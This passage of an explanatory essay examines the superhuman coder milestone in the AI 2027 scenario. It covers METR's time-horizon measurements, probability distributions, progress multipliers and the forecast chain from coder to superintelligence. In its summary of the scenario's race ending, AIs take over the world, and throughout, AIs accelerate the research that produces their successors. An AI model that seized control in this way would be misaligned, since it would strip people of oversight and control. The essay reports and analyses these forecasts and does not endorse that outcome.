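# The superhuman coder milestone in AI 2027 and how its predicted date has changed

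## The scenario, its authors and the ideas needed to follow the forecasts

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence in the form of a story. It begins in mid-2025 and proceeds month by month once it reaches 2027. Five people published it online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had published a similar scenario in August 2021. Eli Lifland held first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was finishing his degrees at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' material to make it enjoyable to read. The group is called the AI Futures Project.

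The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) and comments from more than 100 people. They considered the story better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, because up to then they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the AI Futures Project warned that events could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than described.

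The plot follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AIs that can help with AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's work on algorithms 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. In March 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all the company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. The company runs 200,000 copies, and AI takes over more and more of the research that produces the next AI. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December 2027, and AIs later take over the world. The authors wrote the other ending, the "slowdown", later because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

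A separate document, *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), assesses how likely the March 2027 date was. Unlike the story, which follows one path, the forecast spreads probability over decades. Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the forecast relies heavily on a measurement that METR had published the month before. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also supplied their own estimates.

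### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted to express an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can handle, measured in human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Picking the shell script out of a list of four file names takes a person 3 seconds, writing a small program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

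The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of these tasks. They took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, and one very slow worker distorts it less than they would distort an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

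Models fail more often as tasks get longer. To turn that pattern into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are numbers that the researchers fit to each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

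An invented model with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1 has a 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, chance of success on a one-hour task. Its chance is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The best models had horizons of about these lengths when the scenario came out; the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* put them at 15 to 60 minutes.

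Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, according to METR's (2026) post on its modelling assumptions. Some of that gap is real unreliability, and some comes from the shape of the curve. When the post's author changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the better record because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks. A forecast of when AIs will reach a given horizon therefore means little unless it also states the success rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons can move in opposite directions.

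A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page which METR updates as it tests new systems, explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

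The human used for comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A person who already knows the code would often be much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The measured horizon depends on the kind of task too. In a METR (2026) post on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves using a computer by looking at the screen.

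The same post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Long tasks are scarce, and most of the longest have no measured human times. When METR (2026) expanded its task set that January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It trusts the trend more than any single figure, since a batch of tasks that is too easy or too hard shifts every model's measured horizon in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

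### Work time

A "one-month" task in these forecasts means a month of full-time work, not a calendar month. Kwa and colleagues count it as 167 working hours, roughly four 40-hour weeks, and Lifland and Jurkovic count a work-year as 2,000 hours. A calendar month has about 730 hours. Going from a 15-minute horizon to 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings, while reaching 730 hours takes between eleven and twelve. At seven months per doubling, mistaking a work-month for a calendar month would put the milestone more than a year too late.

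### Median, modal year and 80% interval

Lifland, Jurkovic and the others did not each pick a date. They gave every year some chance, and those chances have a lopsided shape. An invented forecast for some technology, made at the start of 2026, shows how it works:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 14% | 44% |
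| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 78% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 92% |
| After 2050, or never | 8% | 100% |

The modal year, meaning the most likely one, is 2027. The median is in 2029, so the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by then. The 80% interval runs from late 2026 to about 2048, leaving out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. The distribution is lopsided because the technology cannot arrive before today but may be decades away, and the resulting long tail makes the median later than the modal year. A forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think the technology will probably not arrive by the end of that year.

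Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, his final judgement after adjusting for what the models leave out, had a median of 2030 and an interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, while the forecasters' models all had 2027 among the most likely years. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster.

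The scenario is set in the modal year, the single most likely one, which is a defensible choice because a story has to happen in some year. But 82% of the probability in the table lies outside 2027, and a title that names one year can't show that uncertainty. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the site's opening saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They later objected, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and other newspapers had compared the old modal year with newer medians, which exaggerates any change of view. They also conceded that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

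Lifland and Jurkovic give most of their models' inputs as a median with an 80% interval. For many of these inputs they assume a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve whose median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. For example, one estimate has an interval of 1 to 48 months and a median of 6.9 months, far below the midpoint of 24.5.

### The progress multiplier and research taste

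The forecasters care about programming because of what it might do to the speed of AI research, and they express that speed as a progress multiplier. If a company gets as much research done in one week with AI's help as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5, which is OpenBrain's position in early 2026. The multiplier covers only better algorithms and training methods. More computing power is the other source of progress, and the authors credit each with about half. So when Agent-3 brings a multiplier of 4, Kokotajlo and colleagues translate it into roughly twice the overall pace. (Half the progress at the old speed and half at four times that speed would make 2.5, so they are rounding down.)

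A multiplier is a ratio, so a large one does not mean that rapid progress will last. In the authors' illustration, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year until AI raises the multiplier to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total before it levels off, because the researchers reach the same diminishing returns 100 times sooner.

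Very fast coding speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding, because research also includes waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments and thinking about the results. If an AI writes the code 30 times faster, the four weeks shrink to about a day, but the whole project still takes just over six weeks, a speedup of about 1.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, nonetheless put the multiplier for a superhuman coder at 5, because they expect a company with nearly free programming labour to reorganise its research around it, for example by running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste computing time. They call the figure "just a guess".

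Most of the human contribution that remains after that is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. An AI can be a superhuman coder without having much of it. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its human staff after March 2027 partly because taste is harder to train into an AI than coding. Feedback on taste takes longer to arrive, and there is less data to learn from.

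There is little evidence on how much research taste is worth. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, and they attribute a factor of 3.25 to the choice of experiments. Eight friends are a poor sample, but if the estimate is even roughly right, choosing the right experiments matters enough that perfect programming would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

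The forecasters pushed back their date for the superhuman coder during 2025 and moved it earlier again during 2026. Since December 2025 they have instead forecast a somewhat weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

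## What a superhuman coder is and why the scenario turns on it

Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 definition of a superhuman coder sets requirements for both the number of AI agents and their speed. With 5% of its computing budget, an AI company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, the staff who build and run its experiments. On average, those agents would finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition is stricter than that of the Automated Coder, the milestone that later replaced it.

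### The clauses of the definition

To count as a superhuman coder, an AI must need no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic chose that limit because they expected AI companies to be using about that share for automated research by the time the milestone was reached. An AI that matched the best engineer at the required speed but needed half the company's chips wouldn't count. To run it, the company would have to take those chips away from training and experiments.

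The number of agents depends on the size of the staff, which the group's two documents count differently. Lifland and Jurkovic count research engineers, while Kokotajlo and Lifland, in an otherwise nearly identical definition, count human researchers. A company with 200 research engineers and 300 other researchers would need 6,000 agents under the first definition and 15,000 under the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the headcount they would have projected in 2025 for a company without automated research, so that a company can't lower the bar by dismissing staff. One agent may consist of several copies of a model, for instance when the copies all attempt the same task and the agent keeps the best attempt.

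Speed here is measured by the time it takes to finish a task, so an AI that wrote code 30 times faster than a person but needed three attempts at each task would fall short. The forecasters leave out the time an agent spends waiting for experiments to run and other delays that faster thinking can't shorten. The 30 is an average, so an agent may be slower on some tasks if it is faster on others.

The AI also has to handle every kind of coding that AI research involves, including tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. The definition doesn't cover deciding what to work on, so a person may still choose which experiments the AI carries out.

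The forecasters expected the first superhuman coder to have some research taste anyway, but their estimates of how much differed. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that its taste would at least match that of the median researcher at a leading company, and a footnote to their estimates gives a figure as high as the 80th percentile. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected the 25th percentile. Lifland worked on both documents, so the difference probably reflects how little evidence the group had.

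### A company with 200 research engineers

A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, 30 for each engineer. Each agent would do in one working day what takes the company's best engineer 30, so a 2,000-hour work-year would shrink to about 67 hours, or less than three days of running nonstop. If the company owned a million chips, all the agents together would have to run on at most 50,000 of them, or about eight chips each.

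A company has to meet every one of the numbers to reach the milestone. If the same 6,000 agents needed 20% of its chips, it could run only 1,500 of them on the 5% that the definition allows. It wouldn't have a superhuman coder, even though it might still be writing code faster than any company in history.

In the story, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the AI Futures Project equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. That would be enough to meet the definition of a superhuman coder for a company with up to about 1,670 research engineers. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run them, slightly over the definition's limit.

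The smaller company's 6,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as a top engineer, would get more done than 180,000 top engineers, or 900 for each human engineer. One engineer working 30 times as fast is worth more than 30 working side by side, because 30 people have to divide the work, wait for one another's results and sort out their misunderstandings.

Lifland made an allowance for this in a correction that he added to the timelines forecast in December 2025. He assumed an exponent of 2, so that an agent working *s* times as fast is worth *s*² ordinary workers:

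$$\text{equivalent workers per engineer} = 30 \times 30^2 = 27{,}000$$

For the company with 200 engineers, this is equivalent to 5.4 million extra engineers. The exponent, which is an assumption, makes speed count for more than the number of copies. If an AI learns to do a task with a tenth of the text it used to generate, it finishes ten times faster, which counts as a hundredfold gain in labour, while running ten times as many copies counts as only a tenfold gain.

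### From 27,000 times the labour to five times the progress

Research speeds up far less than that. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding within a project would go about 100 times faster, because the agents outnumber the engineers and all work at the level of the best one. For AI research as a whole, their progress multiplier is 5. They got there by estimating how a company would change the way it works:

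| Change | Effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Losing less computing time to bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots, because the agents are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 times |

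Multiplying the geometric means of the ranges gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89, or about 5.8. This matches the forecasters' total, which has a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 and which they rounded down to 5.

Moving computing power between projects matters most. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, partly because a single team would leave many of them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a team that went from 20% of the chips to all of them would work only about 1.5 times as fast. If code took almost no time to write, they think the team would work about five times as fast, because it could start each experiment soon after the last one ended.

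None of these ranges is based on data, and the forecasters had reason to distrust the method. When they used it to estimate the multiplier for the next stage, an AI that is also the best researcher, it gave 417. They thought that was too high and relied on surveys instead, which gave about 25. The coder's multiplier of 5 comes from the same method, and they had no second method to compare it with.

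Other estimates from the same group are close to 5. OpenBrain's multiplier in the story is 4. In the timelines forecast, Jurkovic's median is 5.5 (80% interval 2 to 20) and Lifland's is 8.5 (2.5 to 40). Work that takes humans four years would take a year at a multiplier of 4 and less than six months at 8.5.

### From coder to superintelligence

The superhuman coder, Agent-3, matters to the scenario because OpenBrain uses it to develop a better AI researcher. Agent-3 is weak at research taste and at coordinating large projects, so the company uses its nearly free programming labour to build training environments that teach those skills. In one environment, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their results are. By September 2027 this has produced Agent-4, a single copy of which is better at AI research than any human. Some 300,000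 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which is twice as far beyond the best human researcher as that researcher is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. The takeoff forecast covers the same stages, on the assumption that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power for training stops growing:

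| Stage | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next stage | Median date in the forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
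| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, again at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers. The superintelligent researcher is far better at that job than the best human, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert the human years into calendar time by dividing them by a multiplier that rises as the work proceeds. Four years of human research would take almost ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. The simulation gives a median of about four months because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the work and the gap may not exist.

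The three medians in the table add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into 13 months. At a constant multiplier of 5, the same work would take more than 23 years. The superhuman coder starts the acceleration, but nearly all of the forecast's speed comes from the stages after it.

Those later figures are weaker still. For the multiplier of 25, the forecasters started with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast, which leaves each of them with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their work to 60% of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 40% because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power, and they guessed 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of roughly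 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then cut the result by about half, to 26, because the AIs would think alike.

A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave an estimate of 24 after adjustments. The agreement provides limited reassurance because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 and the two surveys together cover only eleven people.

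The 19 years between the two kinds of researcher come from a rule about diminishing returns. The forecasters estimated that building an AI as good as a median researcher takes about ten years' worth of research. They guessed that matching the best researcher would take five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so the total is multiplied by 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to 33.75, a difference of about 19. If they had guessed ten more years instead of five, the same rule would give 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. So even if the coder arrives on time, they leave some chance that the later stages take the rest of the century.

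Forecasters from FutureSearch expected a slower start, with a median of 0.55 years between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, compared with 0.3 years in AI 2027. They estimated that the next step would take a year.

### The case for putting coding first

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and implementing them, and they expect AIs to master implementation first. AIs can learn from a great deal of human-written code. Companies can also generate practice problems in bulk and grade them automatically, because a computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an experiment was worth running.

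Because code is easy to check, progress in coding is also easy to measure. The forecasters got a date by extending a trend measured on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. A similar trend would have been much harder to establish for research taste.

AI companies also have strong reasons to want an automated programmer. In the story, OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival and American competitors, and the more of its own research it automates, the faster it can progress. Its own code is also unusually relevant training data. A company that believed in the chain of stages would focus on coding even if some other profession were equally easy to automate.

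Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that some of a superhuman coder's work, like research, is hard to grade, such as writing secure, clean code that faithfully captures what a scientist had in mind. Unless companies solve that problem, the superhuman coder will arrive later than test results imply. A solution might also work for research taste, in which case the superhuman researcher could follow quickly.

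The forecasters give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AIs. They give a 55% chance that it will lack some research skills only because its training didn't teach them, and a 30% chance that closing the gap is a scientific problem that would take humans years to solve.

### Computing power as the limit

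Faster coding won't help AI researchers much if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If coding takes four weeks of a ten-week project, making it near-instant speeds up the project by a factor of only about 1.6. To reach a multiplier of 5, coding would have to take up 80% of the time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the time researchers now spend on each activity doesn't limit how much AI can speed up progress, because better choices can make each experiment worth more. They imagine an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't speed up their implementation, which takes half of the researchers' time. It could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing better experiments. That is correct, but it doesn't support the case for the superhuman coder, whose definition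 leaves out choosing experiments. That case has to rest on the guesses about moving chips between projects and wasting fewer of them.

Scott Alexander takes up the same dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. His side argues that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need computing power. Smarter researchers might need fewer experiments, but then the acceleration can't begin until AIs are better than human researchers. If the sceptics are right, the turning point moves from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and March 2027 matters much less in the story.

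Kokotajlo and Lifland also point out that AI companies pay their top researchers enormous sums, which would make little sense if computing power alone determined progress. But the companies pay for research taste as well as programming, and the high salaries are better evidence for the importance of taste than for the importance of coding. The AI Futures Project has since moved some way toward the sceptics. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the older model did, in large part because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before that point.

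### Research taste as the scarce skill

A commenter under the AI Futures Project's post on the forum LessWrong argued that coding was never the bottleneck. In the commenter's experience, excellent AI engineers can implement a new paper or a well-specified idea within hours. The commenter thought the slow parts were having a good idea and finding the exact version of it that works, and that language models were bad at both.

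The takeoff forecast accepts much of this. In its main case, elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents, which is why a hundredfold speedup in coding becomes only a fivefold speedup in research. It says a superhuman coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, which the fivefold estimate leaves out. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the gain. If good engineers need only hours to implement an idea, then research is already limited by computing power or a shortage of ideas, and faster coding can't do much about a shortage of ideas.

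Agent-3 could still matter in that case, because OpenBrain also uses its coding to build the environments that train Agent-3 itself in research taste. Whether this would work depends on finding a way to score research when the results are hard to judge. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest having AIs predict an experiment's result before it runs, or training a model only on material more than six months old and asking it to pick out the breakthroughs of the past six months. They say reliable answers for such tasks seem very hard to get, which "could be a huge conceptual blocker", although they don't think this affects every task.

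### Other forecasts and their turning points

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) uses the superhuman coder as a proxy for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the mental work that people do. But an AI could fully meet the definition of a superhuman coder and still be poor at choosing experiments, let alone at law or medicine. The proxy works only if general ability follows soon after coding, which the rest of the chain is supposed to establish.

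Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has a model called GATE in which automated coding has no such special role. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, investment drives software research in GATE, and better AIs don't directly do the research that produces their successors. The resulting takeoff is slower, although the early milestones come somewhat sooner.

Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from using it throughout the economy, since research and development account for only about 20% of the growth in workers' productivity. They also think AI research needs such a broad range of abilities that companies might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the range of abilities but expect AI companies to automate their own research early anyway, because the companies have the incentive and the data, and the work happens entirely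 on computers.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds is closer to *AI 2027*, but its turning point is the full automation of AI research, which corresponds to the superhuman researcher. Davidson gave a 65% chance that better software alone would then produce runaway progress. He differs from Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly over *r*, the number of times the value of AI labour doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. When *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

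Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for *r* is 4, while Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time they wrote. Increasing total research by half would multiply the value of AI labour by about 5 (1.5⁴) under their estimate, but by only 1.6 (1.5^1.2) under Davidson's later one.

Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that the older methods could never reach with any amount of computing power, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. They acknowledge that such gains are harder to measure.

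## The first dating method: extending the trend in task length

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in two ways when a company would build a superhuman coder. The simpler method extends the trend METR had measured in the length of task that AI can handle. They started from the length that the best AI could handle in early 2025, judged what length a superhuman coder would need to handle, and calculated how long the trend would take to get there. They then added time for making the AI fast and cheap, allowed for the help that AI would give researchers along the way, and subtracted a little because companies have better models than the ones they have released.

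A simulation picked a value from each input's range and calculated a date, many times over, and the spread of those dates is the forecast. A date calculated by hand from the middle values, using the same formulas, won't exactly match the simulation's median, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter.

### Where the trend starts

The extrapolation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the model's 50% horizon as 59 minutes. That is almost two doublings longer, so starting from the 50% figure and changing nothing else would make the predicted date about nine months earlier.

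Lifland set the required success rate at 80%, counting a success only if the AI finished the task at least as quickly as METR's human testers. METR's time for each task leaves out the testers who failed, so even an equally skilled person would miss that deadline more than half the time. A success rate below 50% might therefore be enough for an AI whose skills were as well rounded as a person's. But AIs in 2025 were much more uneven. Lifland guessed that one with a 40% success rate would reach only 45–50% if it had ten times as long, and that the bar for such an AI might have to be 90% or more. He lowered the bar to 80%, a rate for which METR already published figures, because he expected a superhuman coder to be better at planning and at correcting its own mistakes.

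The simulation treats the 15 minutes as exact, although METR's estimates change. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a March 2026 METR estimate of about 20 minutes for the same model. Starting from 20 minutes would bring the predicted date forward by less than two months.

### The horizon a superhuman coder would need

Lifland first considered real work at an AI company, measuring tasks by how long the best engineers would take to do them. His median estimate was that the AI would need to handle six-month tasks, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and he thought it very unlikely that handling tasks shorter than a week would be enough.

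He then converted this into a horizon on METR's tasks, and the median rose to 10 years. He guessed that the most important difference between METR's tidy tasks and real projects was that engineers on real projects get poor feedback on the quality of their work. METR's testers were also competent but not the best in the field, and on problems in METR's own software, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Slower testers make tasks look longer, so an AI gets a longer horizon than it would if compared with a company's best staff. There were also reasons for a lower figure, since a newcomer on a long project has time to learn the code and some of METR's automatic scoring is harsher than real life.

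After the conversion, Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. The AI Futures Project explained that he thought an AI might need a horizon that long on METR's scale before it could do a few months of real work, not that anyone would plan 1,200-year projects. His worry is coherent, but the number is very hard to check because it is far beyond any task METR had timed, and his conversion factor is a judgement about how misleading a test at that length would be.

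Jurkovic's median was only 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two work-years. He pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of about 90 minutes when scored the same way as the AIs, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks by the time it reached 90 minutes. The AI Futures Project says the testers scored low because they tended to give up. Few people will spend months on an artificial task for limited pay, so the 90-minute figure is poor evidence of what engineers can do in their jobs.

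Jurkovic also thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. Kwa and colleagues had also chosen one month, but for a lower target, AI that would transform the economy. They chose it partly because a new employee starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon could learn how a company works as a person does. If a superhuman coder is a harder target, as the AI Futures Project argued, Jurkovic's median makes little allowance for the added difficulty.

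### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings between the two horizons is

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, is an 80,000-fold increase, which takes about 16.3 doublings. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 work-months, or 240 hours at 160 hours per month, is a 960-fold increase, which takes about 9.9 doublings.

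The forecasters could estimate the doubling time from several trends. The horizon on METR's tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for AIs to fix, it had doubled every 2.5 months since late 2023. The trend since 2019 was more robust than the recent ones, which came from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

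If every doubling takes the same time *d*, the total is

$$T = n \times d$$

which gives about 73 months for Lifland's horizon and 45 for Jurkovic's. This is exponential growth, which looks like a straight line on METR's chart because the chart's vertical scale is logarithmic.

The forecasters also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and the total is

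$$T = d + 0.9d + 0.9^2d + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}d = d \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

Now Lifland's horizon takes about 37 months and Jurkovic's about 29. The 16th doubling, from roughly four work-years to eight, takes only four weeks.

As *n* grows, 0.9*ⁿ* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10*d*, or 45 months. An AI on this curve therefore passes every finite horizon, however long, within 45 months. Critics soon objected to this property.

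The table applies both formulas to the middle and the ends of each forecaster's interval, with a doubling time of 4.5 months:

| Required horizon | Whose estimate | Doublings | Months if doublings stay constant | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Jurkovic, low end | 6.0 | 27 | 21 |
| 1 work-month | Lifland, low end | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 work-months | Jurkovic, median | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
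| 2 work-years | Jurkovic, high end | 14.0 | 63 | 35 |
| 10 work-years | Lifland, median | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 work-years | Lifland, high end | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

Since the two forecasters used the same doubling time, all the differences in the table come from the required horizon and the shape of the curve. Raising the required horizon from one work-month to 1,200 work-years adds more than five years to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but 13 months if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland would have liked to give very long horizons even more weight, but he expected the trend to be steep by then anyway.

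Every figure changes in proportion to the doubling time. With METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, Lifland's 73 months would become 114 and his 37 would become 57. But the doubling time at least came from measurements. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the method's biggest limitations were probably the other two inputs. He said the curve's shape is very hard to set and people "disagree wildly" about the ability that full automation of coding requires.

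### Why the doublings might get shorter

Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would stay constant (exponential growth), 45% that they would shrink (superexponential growth) and 10% that each doubling would take 10% longer than the last. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the last case, it would take about 14 years to reach Lifland's horizon and six to reach Jurkovic's. Lifland told the podcast that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he didn't know of much evidence for it and many people disagreed, so he gave it about the same weight as exponential growth.

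His evidence was the recent speedup, from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.5. Kwa and colleagues suggested that it might come from companies training models to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought the speedup could continue, or could be a one-time gain that ends once the easy improvements run out. A switch from one constant rate to a faster one would also look much like continuing acceleration over a single year. And the forecasters had already used the speedup when they lowered the doubling time from seven months to 4.5, so they counted the same few data points twice, each time moving the date earlier.

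By December 2025 the forecasters accepted that the speedup wasn't strong evidence. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a reply to a pseudonymous blogger, they relied mainly on two conceptual arguments and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

One argument is that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks should take more progress than going from 1,000 years to 2,000, because the skills needed for long tasks carry over from one task to another. A person who takes on a project lasting several months breaks it into parts, works on one at a time, notices mistakes and revises the plan. A two-year project involves the same steps more often than a one-year project, so someone who can do the shorter one needs to learn little more. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, such as the commands of a particular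 programming tool, and learning one helps little with the next.

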